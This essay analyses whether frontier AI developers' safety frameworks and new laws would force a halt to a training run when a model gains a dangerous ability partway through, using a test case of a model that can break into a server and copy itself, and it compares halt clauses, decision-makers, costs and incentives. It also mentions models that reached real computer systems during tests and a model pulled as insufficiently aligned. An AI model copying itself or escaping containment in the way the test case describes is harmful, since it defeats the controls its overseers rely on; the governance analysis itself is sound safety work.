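In the example run, training ends on day 41 if the developer must stop once it can't rule out a crossing. If the developer may wait for experts to confirm a crossing, training could continue for about two more weeks, until day 55, and the model would get another 14 percent of the run's computation.

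A ban on release has no effect on day 40, because the developer did not plan to release the model before day 100. A ban on training more powerful models is better, but it does not make clear whether the developer may finish a run already under way.

The word "may" adds very little, since a company is always free to pause its own training. A halt that lasts only until a safety standard exists could be very short, because a company might write the standard in a week but need a year to meet it.

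Of the ways a developer could avoid a required stop, revising the framework is the easiest to overlook. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's board approves changes, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic published new versions on 24 February, 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026. If the example run had started on 24 February, the version in force on day 40 would have been three days old, and two more would have appeared before the run ended. Most of these revisions were small, but a large one could go through the same procedure, so anyone running the exercise has to decide whether players may revise the framework during it.

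### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained the best-known halt clause. The company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to GovAI, the promise also covered deployment.

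The second version kept the promise in a broader form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable, so the commitment covered training as well as deployment. From October 2024, the company also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model might have crossed that threshold.

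Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as requiring Anthropic to stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The actual wording was less strict. It required the risk to be acceptable, and Anthropic itself defined what was acceptable.

Anthropic also adjusted the thresholds and the safeguards. Under its first policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not call for the stronger safeguards. The model in the test case has roughly this ability, so by 2025 Anthropic's pause might not have applied to it.

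In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the model's refusals, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That may well be right, but a company that can redefine adequate safeguards just before it needs them can end or avoid a halt without building any new safeguards.

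### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and no longer contained the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the company's main reason as a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a blunter remark to *TIME*, quoted by Semafor, an executive questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

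Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was never as binding as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He admits that readers could easily get a different impression.

AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes the institute's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, who understood the policy to mean that if Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to control them, the company "would stop building them". In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed complaints about Anthropic, including the loss of its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with his own list, which included the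 delayed release of Mythos. Zvi accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were costly. They are decent evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back when nothing forces it to, but outsiders can't use them to predict what it will do next time.

The collective action argument is strongest for long halts. If adequate protection requires security that nobody yet knows how to build, a company that waits for it could fall too far behind to compete. The argument is much weaker for the short halt needed first when a model crosses a threshold mid-run. If a rival is two months behind, as in the test case, and the developer stops for ten days to secure its checkpoints and restrict internal use, it still has a lead of about fifty days when it resumes. Anthropic could have dropped the open-ended pause and kept a promise of a short one, but version 3 doesn't distinguish between the two.

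### What Anthropic still promises

The remaining halt clauses are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines by one threshold, the automation of AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubled, probably because of automated research, in a way that seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

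Anthropic's policy does not require it to delay for any other dangerous capability. The policy calls for stronger protections if a model could help a well-funded team create a new pathogen, but Anthropic has not promised to stop training such a model.

For a highly capable model, the commitment depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
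| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly for its safety | Delay until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good |
| A rival is close and its safeguards are weak | None |
| Anthropic can't tell which situation it is in | Use its best judgement |

The developer in the test case has a rival two months behind and knows little about that rival's safeguards, so it would be in one of the last two rows, as would most developers in a close race. Under version 3, a developer's ignorance about the competition counts in favour of continuing, whereas under version 2 its ignorance about the model counted in favour of stopping.

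Even in the first row, a halt shrinks the lead that the commitment depends on. Suppose Anthropic were six months ahead and considered a lead of under three months insignificant. If rivals kept moving at the same speed, the commitment would lapse after about three months, whether or not the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic has also made the trigger harder to reach. In April 2026, it compared the speed of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without that help. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while other causes halved it, this could cross the threshold under the April wording but not under the July wording. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define precisely.

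The threshold may have become relevant very soon afterwards. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report from early November 2026, describes a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that future models might soon reach it. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it had not always noticed quickly when its development sped up. It had not then found any current model above the threshold, and it was considering another update to the policy. Later in November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. This article is an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* story, and it has too little detail to establish that a model had crossed the threshold.

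Outside the appendix, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The clarification means that the appendix isn't a complete list of when Anthropic might stop, but it doesn't require Anthropic to do anything.

Anthropic used that kind of freedom at the end of November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. Under a pause in general release, the example run would still train until day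 100.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Among the large developers' frameworks, OpenAI's has the clearest halt clause. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping someone with basic training create a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it opens a new route, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

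OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level, but some duties begin earlier. The company must protect the model with strong security controls during development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The entries for all three areas give nearly the same instruction. For biology, it is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

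The word "specified" weakens the commitment. Read alone, the sentence lets training resume once OpenAI has written down a Critical standard, even if it hasn't met that standard. A separate rule partly addresses this by requiring safeguards for a Critical model to sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Together, the two rules seem to mean that training should wait until the safeguards work. But only the first rule contains the word "halt", and it stops applying once the standard exists. After that, a second model that crossed the same threshold would not trigger an automatic stop.

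When OpenAI published this text in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. That plan was sensible for gradual progress, but a model that jumped to Critical on day 40 would have arrived before the update, and staff would have had to halt until OpenAI had written a standard from scratch. OpenAI has since had to deal with a Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, so anyone testing the company's commitments should first check whether the update has replaced this text.

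The framework is also less strict about what triggers a stop than about the stop itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. The framework doesn't explicitly require development to stop during that research, which in the test case would cover the days when experts are still at work. As a partial remedy, if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on the safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. With nightly tests, that work could begin on about day 36, four days before the crossing.

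OpenAI has two tests for Critical capability in AI self-improvement. One, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, requires the company to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A jump on day 40 could therefore meet only the other test, which requires a superhuman research agent.

### When a rival is less careful

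OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it lower the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has created or released a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

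The clause concerns the level of safeguards and doesn't mention a halt. It could still make a halt shorter, because a lower standard takes less time to specify and meet.

OpenAI keeps its full duties until it can confirm that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic's appendix gives it a duty to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. On day 40 a developer is unlikely to know much about what other companies are training, so OpenAI's commitment would still apply, while Anthropic would have no duty to delay.

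OpenAI's conditions also have a weakness, because the company itself decides whether it has met them. Outsiders could immediately check only whether it had made a public announcement. That announcement would still warn them that the standard had dropped, whereas under Anthropic's appendix a company that simply believed it had lost its lead would not have to announce anything.

### Google DeepMind's response plan

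Google DeepMind ties its commitments to Critical Capability Levels. In a passage that METR quotes, the company describes these as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The levels cover misuse, automated machine learning research and misalignment. The company aims to set its alarms below these levels, so its process can start before a model reaches one. An alarm leads to a response plan, which may include pausing.

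A plan can fit the situation better than an automatic halt. If the main danger on day 40 is theft of the weights, restricting access to the saved checkpoints might do more good than stopping the run. If another model is dangerous mainly because people inside the company are using it, withdrawing the internal version is more urgent than stopping training.

The drawback is that training continues by default while people write the plan. Suppose the alarm goes off on day 36, the model crosses the threshold on day 40, and the plan is ready on day 50. Even if the plan includes a pause, the model will have trained above the threshold for ten days. If the plan doesn't include a pause, the company will still have followed its procedure. METR counts Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but for testing purposes its clause permits a halt rather than requires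 one.

### The wider field

For the five companies below other than Anthropic and OpenAI, the table uses wording and findings METR recorded in December 2025. Companies revise their frameworks often, so a tester should check the current version before using any row.

| Company | Wording to notice | Can the clause stop training? | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Yes, but only for a model that automates AI research, and only in some competitive situations | It no longer believes it has a significant lead |
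| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Halt further development" | Yes, at Critical | It specifies the missing standard, or lowers it because of a rival |
| Google DeepMind | "Absent mitigation measures" | Yes, if the response plan includes a pause | The plan chooses another measure |
| Meta | "We will stop development" | Yes, at its critical level | It finds that it can mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft | Risk levels for "informing decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" | Yes, by METR's count | It judges its mitigations sufficient |
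| Amazon | "Will apply appropriate safeguards" | No, only deployment | It decides which safeguards are appropriate |
| xAI | Procedures it "may utilize" | No, only deployment | The word "may" |

Meta's commitment to stop is worded as firmly as any, but it applies only if Meta assesses a model as having reached the critical threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated". In the test case, the safeguards are possible but need another three months. Under a strict reading, Meta must stop because it can't mitigate the risk today, while under a lenient one it may keep training because it can mitigate the risk given that time. The wording supports either reading, and a company under pressure will probably find the second more natural.

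Meta's thresholds may give it a second way to avoid stopping the run, because they depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's public model offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own model was no longer unique in doing so. This would work much like a clause on rivals, but without the conditions OpenAI attaches to its own.

Amazon's framework requires action once evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has passed a threshold, so the crossing must be confirmed first. The development team "will" then apply safeguards. This wording creates a real obligation, but the company could meet it while the model continued training.

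METR's count of eight also includes Anthropic on the basis of version 2.2 of its framework, which the company replaced two months later. Version 3.4 would probably still qualify, because it contains conditions under which Anthropic will delay development. But those conditions exclude most of the dangers that the earlier promise covered, and a yes-or-no count doesn't show this change.

### What staff must do on day 40

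This analysis assumes the case most favorable to the frameworks, in which staff already know on day 40 what the model can do. Their duties depend heavily on which ability the model has gained. The table compares the frameworks of the two companies whose wording is specific enough to apply.

| New ability on day 40 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a server and copying itself there, as in the test case | No threshold for this ability; the nearest one, on sabotage by misaligned systems, leads to reporting; training may continue | Probably High in cybersecurity: strong security now, and safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use; training may continue |
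| Coaching a novice through making a known weapon | Maintain existing protections; training may continue | High: strong security now, misuse safeguards before release; training may continue |
| Enabling experts to create a dangerous new pathogen | Extend those protections to more uses; training may continue | Critical: halt until OpenAI has specified the standard |
| Doing the work of the whole research staff | Delay only in the first two competitive situations | Critical: the same halt |

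OpenAI's framework lists self-copying as a Research Category, meaning an area it studies but hasn't attached firm safeguards to. The response it lists is to convert the category into a tracked one, so the discovery in effect leads first to a change in the document. The model in the test case comes under the firm rules only because it also has to break into a server. Even then it is probably High, since Critical would require it to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or to carry out new kinds of attacks given only a general goal.

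The other companies' thresholds vary in the same way. Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so self-copying would count only because of the hacking involved. Of the remaining companies, Microsoft is the most likely to have a clause that applies, because its framework includes advanced autonomy and METR found a condition in it for halting development. Google DeepMind's misalignment levels might also apply, in which case staff would start on a response plan. xAI lists loss of control as a risk but has no condition that would stop the run.

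None of these texts clearly requires staff to stop the example run on day 40 because of the ability the model has in the test case. The firmest duty that day is probably OpenAI's, which applies to the version due for release inside the company on day 41. If that release counts as large-scale internal use, staff must delay it until the safeguards against misbehaviour are ready, while the training run continues.

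## Who can stop a run, and what stopping costs

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction. Its monitoring also halts a job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet.

In the test case, the automatic stop would not help on day 41. The nightly check has just recorded at least 30 successful self-copies in 300 attempts, but the model made them in a sealed environment and never reached the internet. A person has to order the stop, and the engineers who see the result may not have the authority to do so.

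### Anthropic's two executives

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together after receiving the specialists' assessment and their colleagues' comments. Anthropic's policy gives them the decision on development plans as well as deployment, so they clearly can stop a training run.

The policy doesn't cover a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. If the officer wants to halt a run on day 41 and the chief executive doesn't, training continues while they argue, because nobody has to approve each additional day.

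The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when its justification for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with other developers' risks. This exception could matter in the test case, where the obvious argument for continuing is that a rival is two months behind. But the executives approve the written justification, and they could base it on Anthropic's own safeguards and mention the rival only briefly.

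The Trust can also ask for an outside review, and it has to approve the reviewers. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. If the board received a report on day 41, their comments might not arrive until day 78.

An engineer who disagrees with the decision can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informal questions about possible breaches. The company promises a prompt investigation and protection from retaliation. However, its policy probably doesn't require a halt for a model that can copy itself, so the engineer would have no breach to report.

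### OpenAI's chief executive and board

At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's framework lets this person decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms.

A chief executive could use this freedom to continue a run without hearing the advisers, but also to stop one within minutes instead of waiting for a meeting. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision and order a different course, a power that Anthropic's policy doesn't explicitly give its own board. But the directors would have to find out in time, and the framework sets no deadline for telling them. If a danger develops quickly, staff can ask the advisory group for a fast track, but that has no deadline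 either.

Most of these procedures concern deployment. The advisory group mainly reviews each deployment the framework covers, and the chief executive's listed duties include deciding whether to deploy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, has a similar gap. OpenAI won't deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high, and it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. Presumably a model with too much risk shouldn't get that approval, but the document doesn't say that training must stop or who would stop it.

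OpenAI has since moved closer to controlling training itself. By November 2026, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release, and said it "may" discuss these decisions with the advisory group. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Under such a rule, a run would stop unless someone had justified continuing it. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on the framework.

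The test result on day 41 is earlier and better evidence than the odd log on day 55, but the log might reach a decision-maker faster. OpenAI has a separate plan for safety incidents, under which response teams investigate and contain a problem after an employee or a monitoring system raises it. A high test score might not count as an incident under that plan.

The people on these routes may also have changed. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that the company was rewriting the framework itself that August. Anyone testing OpenAI's commitments should ask for the names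 of the people who now write and receive the report, and check whether they can be reached at weekends.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan after an alarm. The framework lists three councils as examples: Google DeepMind's councils for artificial general intelligence safety and for responsibility and safety, and Google's trust and compliance council. It doesn't specify which of them handles a particular case, and it names no individual who can halt a run alone.

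General release needs a council's approval of a safety case, so a slow committee delays a release but not a run in progress.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Specialists and colleagues | The Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Who can order a halt | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The chief executive or a designated person, alone | A council, by approving a plan that includes a pause |
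| Who can overrule them | Nobody named; the board and the Trust must approve some decisions to go ahead | The board | Nobody named |
| Deadline for the decision | None | None, even on the fast track | None |
| Do the written procedures cover training? | Yes | Only in part; most concern deployment | Yes, through the response plan |

Suppose the assessment in the test case takes three days, the comments take two and the decision takes one. The order then comes on day 47, after the run has done another 6 percent of its computation. All three frameworks would also allow the order to come on day 60.

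*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, argues that nobody can now impose a pause under rules accepted in advance. It considers management, customers, the companies that finance the computing, public shareholders and the Trust. The essay seems right about rules, which is a separate question from who has the power to stop a run. Anthropic's two executives could stop one immediately, but little in the policy obliges them to.

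### Stopping and restarting

Large training runs stop often. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 chips, according to its 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. It planned 47 of these, for maintenance or to change the settings or data, and faulty hardware caused most of the others. The run still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

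If the example run's 100,000 accelerators fail at the same rate, failures will interrupt training about every half hour. A developer that can train under these conditions can also stop for safety reasons and resume from the latest checkpoint. If it saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses at most an hour's work, worth $250,000 at an assumed $2.50 per accelerator-hour.

### What idle chips cost

At that price, the example run costs $6 million a day and $600 million in total. A two-week halt costs $84 million if the chips sit idle, but other teams can use them, for example to serve customers, run smaller experiments or test the safeguards. The table shows how this cost changes with the price and with the share of chips reassigned to equally valuable work.

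| Price per accelerator-hour | No other use | Half find other work | 90% find other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $67 million | $34 million | $7 million |
| $2.50 | $84 million | $42 million | $8 million |
| $4.00 | $134 million | $67 million | $13 million |

The last column may be optimistic. A cluster built for one enormous job won't necessarily suit thousands of small ones, and moving work onto it takes time. A company short of computing power will find other uses for the cluster sooner than one with spare chips.

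A developer usually has to pay for its chips whether or not it is training. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes regardless of business conditions. Halting a run therefore adds little to the company's bills, but it wastes capacity the company must pay for anyway.

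The example run is small compared with what Anthropic expects to spend on computing capacity. Anthropic expects to pay one supplier, SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Two weeks of those payments would come to about $1.4 billion, 17 times the cost of leaving the example run's chips idle.

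Continuous safeguards can cost more than a short halt. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If the developer in the example needed 20 percent more computation throughout the run, it would pay an extra $120 million. OpenAI accepted that overhead, so a leading developer could probably accept paying $84 million for a halt.

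At these prices, a cheaper way to handle false alarms could be to stop for one day after every alarm while the developer runs the confirmation check. A nightly test with a 1 percent error rate raises one false alarm per 100 nights on average, so each test would cost about $6 million per run, or 1 percent of the total. Five such tests would cost about $30 million. That is a noticeable expense, but the developer would no longer be training a possibly dangerous model while it waited for the result.

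### Delay to release and revenue

Delayed revenue can cost much more than idle chips. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 20 percent, delaying its release by two weeks would hold back about $250 million, three times the bill for idle chips. Some of this money would arrive later, but customers who signed with a rival in the meantime might not come back.

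Anthropic has particular reason to worry about delays, because more than 80 percent of its revenue in the last quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old. A late model wouldn't necessarily lose it that much revenue, since customers tend to move to the newest model when it appears, and many would presumably have kept using the old one. But prices for AI text have fallen steeply, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has had the best model on the market for long.

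A halt in training doesn't always delay release. Suppose the model in the test case can't be released without safeguards that take three months to build. If engineers start on day 41, they finish on day 131. Without a halt, training ends on day 100, 31 days before the safeguards are ready. With a two-week halt, training ends on day 114, still before they are ready. The developer could halt training for up to 31 days without delaying release, as long as work on the safeguards continued and didn't require the finished model.

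A halt also reduces the developer's lead and may delay the help a stronger model could give the company's researchers.

A cancelled release doesn't waste all the training. After OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to use the same base model for further RL training, according to press coverage quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### What Anthropic told investors

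In its 2026 filing for an initial public offering (IPO), which must describe risks to the business, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to a Reuters account carried by Hindustan Times. For the example run, a 30-day delay with idle chips would cost $180 million.

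Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained rivals. Its finances make delays harder to manage. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If growth slowed, Anthropic could run short of cash and face a higher risk of defaulting on its financing agreements.

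In its first policy, in 2023, the company promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training. Version 3.4 has no equivalent promise. Since 2023 the company's fixed commitments have grown to nearly 13 times its annual revenue, measured at the early 2026 rate, so it probably needs that kind of planning more now than it did then.

Anthropic also warned of the opposite danger, that new models could develop so quickly that it might lack time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It could also face lawsuits over harm its models cause. An earlier draft of the filing, described in Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, included the risk that a capability could emerge during training and remain undetected until after deployment. This risk is close to the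 crossing on day 40.

These passages are weaker evidence than they may seem. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of, partly because investors may sue over one they left out. The filing shows that Anthropic considers both delay and unsafe development worth disclosing, but not which it expects to cost more.

OpenAI has been open about the delays, but not about what they cost. In August 2026, when it held back some training to secure its systems, it said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In November it acknowledged that its new requirements for safety cases and evidence of aligned behaviour slow its releases.

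### People who own shares

AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so the people who interpret a worrying test result may lose money if it leads to a halt. Anthropic sought a valuation of about $1 trillion in its share offering. A 1 percent fall in that valuation would cost its shareholders $10 billion, about 120 times the bill for idle chips. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000. Few people would knowingly ignore a catastrophe for that sum, but the potential loss could affect how hard they look for an innocent explanation of an ambiguous result.

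Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there, but it sets no such condition for the two executives who decide. That may be unavoidable when a company's leaders own part of it, but it is a good reason to involve the Trust, whose members own no shares, before the decision.

At OpenAI, a member of the Safety Advisory Group who wants another one-year term also needs to stay on good terms with the leadership the group advises. Annual terms can bring in new people, which may help, but they can also let the leadership replace a member who has become inconvenient.

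Owning shares can also be a reason for caution, since an incident could reduce their value much more than a two-week halt would. Anthropic warned in the filing that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. An incident can also lead to a halt. After some of its models reached real computer systems during tests, Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments. A developer that continues after a warning may have to stop later, for longer and under public pressure.

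### The appeal of one more test

An executive who doesn't want to stop a run can usually ask for another test, which is easier than rejecting the evidence outright. The request looks responsible and is sometimes right. But if training continues during a three-week test, the developer completes another 21 percent of the run's computation before anyone decides whether to stop.

A rough calculation shows why the company may want to wait even when the public would want it to stop. Suppose there is an even chance, p, that the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, suppose each day of further training carries a chance, h, of an incident that a halt would prevent. The loss from that incident, L, would be $1 billion, one of the levels at which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a harm as severe. A one-day halt costs $6 million, so it is worth its cost when p × h × L is greater than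 $6 million.

With these numbers, the halt is worthwhile for society if h is above 1.2 percent. But suppose the company expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, while other people bear the rest. On purely financial grounds, it would continue until h reached 12 percent. If the company could use 90 percent of the chips for other work, these thresholds would fall to 0.12 and 1.2 percent. Redeploying chips saves the company money and so makes it more willing to stop.

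The calculation's weak point is h, which nobody can measure on day 41. Stopping the run leaves the saved checkpoints in place, so h should include only the danger that a halt would remove. The calculation shows the gap between the company's interest and the public's better than it shows when to stop. It also leaves out delayed revenue and the lead over rivals, both of which would widen the gap.

In an exercise, the organiser can check whether a request for more tests is sincere by having the players write down, before each test, the result that would make them halt. If they can't think of one, the test is only a way to delay the decision.

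### If the others carry on

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because one developer's halt may achieve little while others continue. Fudan University's commentary on a later Anthropic proposal describes a pause that would depend on well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopping under the same conditions, with effective verification. That would require both the United States and China to take part.

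The argument applies to the risk from the whole industry, and it is strong there. If the developer in the test case stopped for good, its rival would reach the same capability about two months later, so the halt would only delay the danger and would leave another company in the lead.

If nobody else has a model this capable before day 100, any theft or escape of such a model before then must involve the developer's own. The developer can reduce that risk by restricting access and securing its checkpoints, whatever its rivals do. The claim that others would create the danger anyway is therefore weakest for the leading company, which is also the most likely to face a sudden jump first.

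Other developers may also respond when one holds back. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic, then ahead with Claude Opus 5.5, could hold back its own larger models until the end of the year, and resume if OpenAI released an upgrade or anyone else caught up. The leader would give up little, because the restraint would end once its lead was in danger. Two months later Anthropic paused the general release of its advanced models, but it gave its own safety work as the reason, so the pause is not clear evidence that it was responding to OpenAI.

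There is also evidence that rivals don't wait. When OpenAI slowed down in August, PYMNTS contrasted it with Meta, which was speeding up. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable, but not necessarily to delay development while it does so.

GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it still thinks honesty about limits is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. If GovAI is right that companies watch one another this closely, one company's halt could also influence the others, even if none of them stops that week.

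A developer that keeps training without adequate security may help its rival, which could steal the weights and erase the developer's entire lead. A two-week halt to secure the weights would use up 14 days of a 60-day lead, so it would protect the lead on average if it reduced the chance of such a theft by more than 23 percentage points. For a five-day halt, the threshold would be about 8 percentage points.

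## What the law requires when a threshold is crossed during development

So far, the developer in the test case has been judged only by its own framework and accounts. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have added legal duties. For each law, a tester needs to know whether it applies before release, whether a dangerous capability triggers it, what the developer must do and by when, and whether an authority could stop the training run.

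None of the four laws expressly allows an authority to halt training because of capabilities a model has gained. Two indirect routes come closer: a European code of practice that developers sign voluntarily, and state rules that require developers to follow the frameworks they have published.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations.

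The legal test is therefore capability, with computation used as a proxy. The test concerns a model's general ability compared with other models, not a specific danger such as coaching a novice through making a weapon. A model can enter the class in its first week of training and cross a dangerous threshold on day 40 without any change in its legal status.

The example run would enter the class on day 3, when it passes 10²⁵ operations. This assumes that each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is plausible for 2024-generation chips, so that the run adds about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. At that rate, it passes 10²⁶, the figure in the American state laws, on day 29. Both dates would be earlier with newer chips.

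Article 52, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The Act's drafters expected companies to know early because training takes a lot of planning and companies allocate the computation in advance (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). A developer that knew on day 0 would have to notify the Commission by day 14, which is 26 days before the crossing. The developer has to show in its notice that the model meets the condition, and it can't describe an ability the model doesn't yet have.

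The Commission may also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, if it learns that the model presents systemic risks. Designation could cover a capable model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, such as one fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers. It is little help on day 40, because the model exists only inside the company and the Commission would first have to learn about it.

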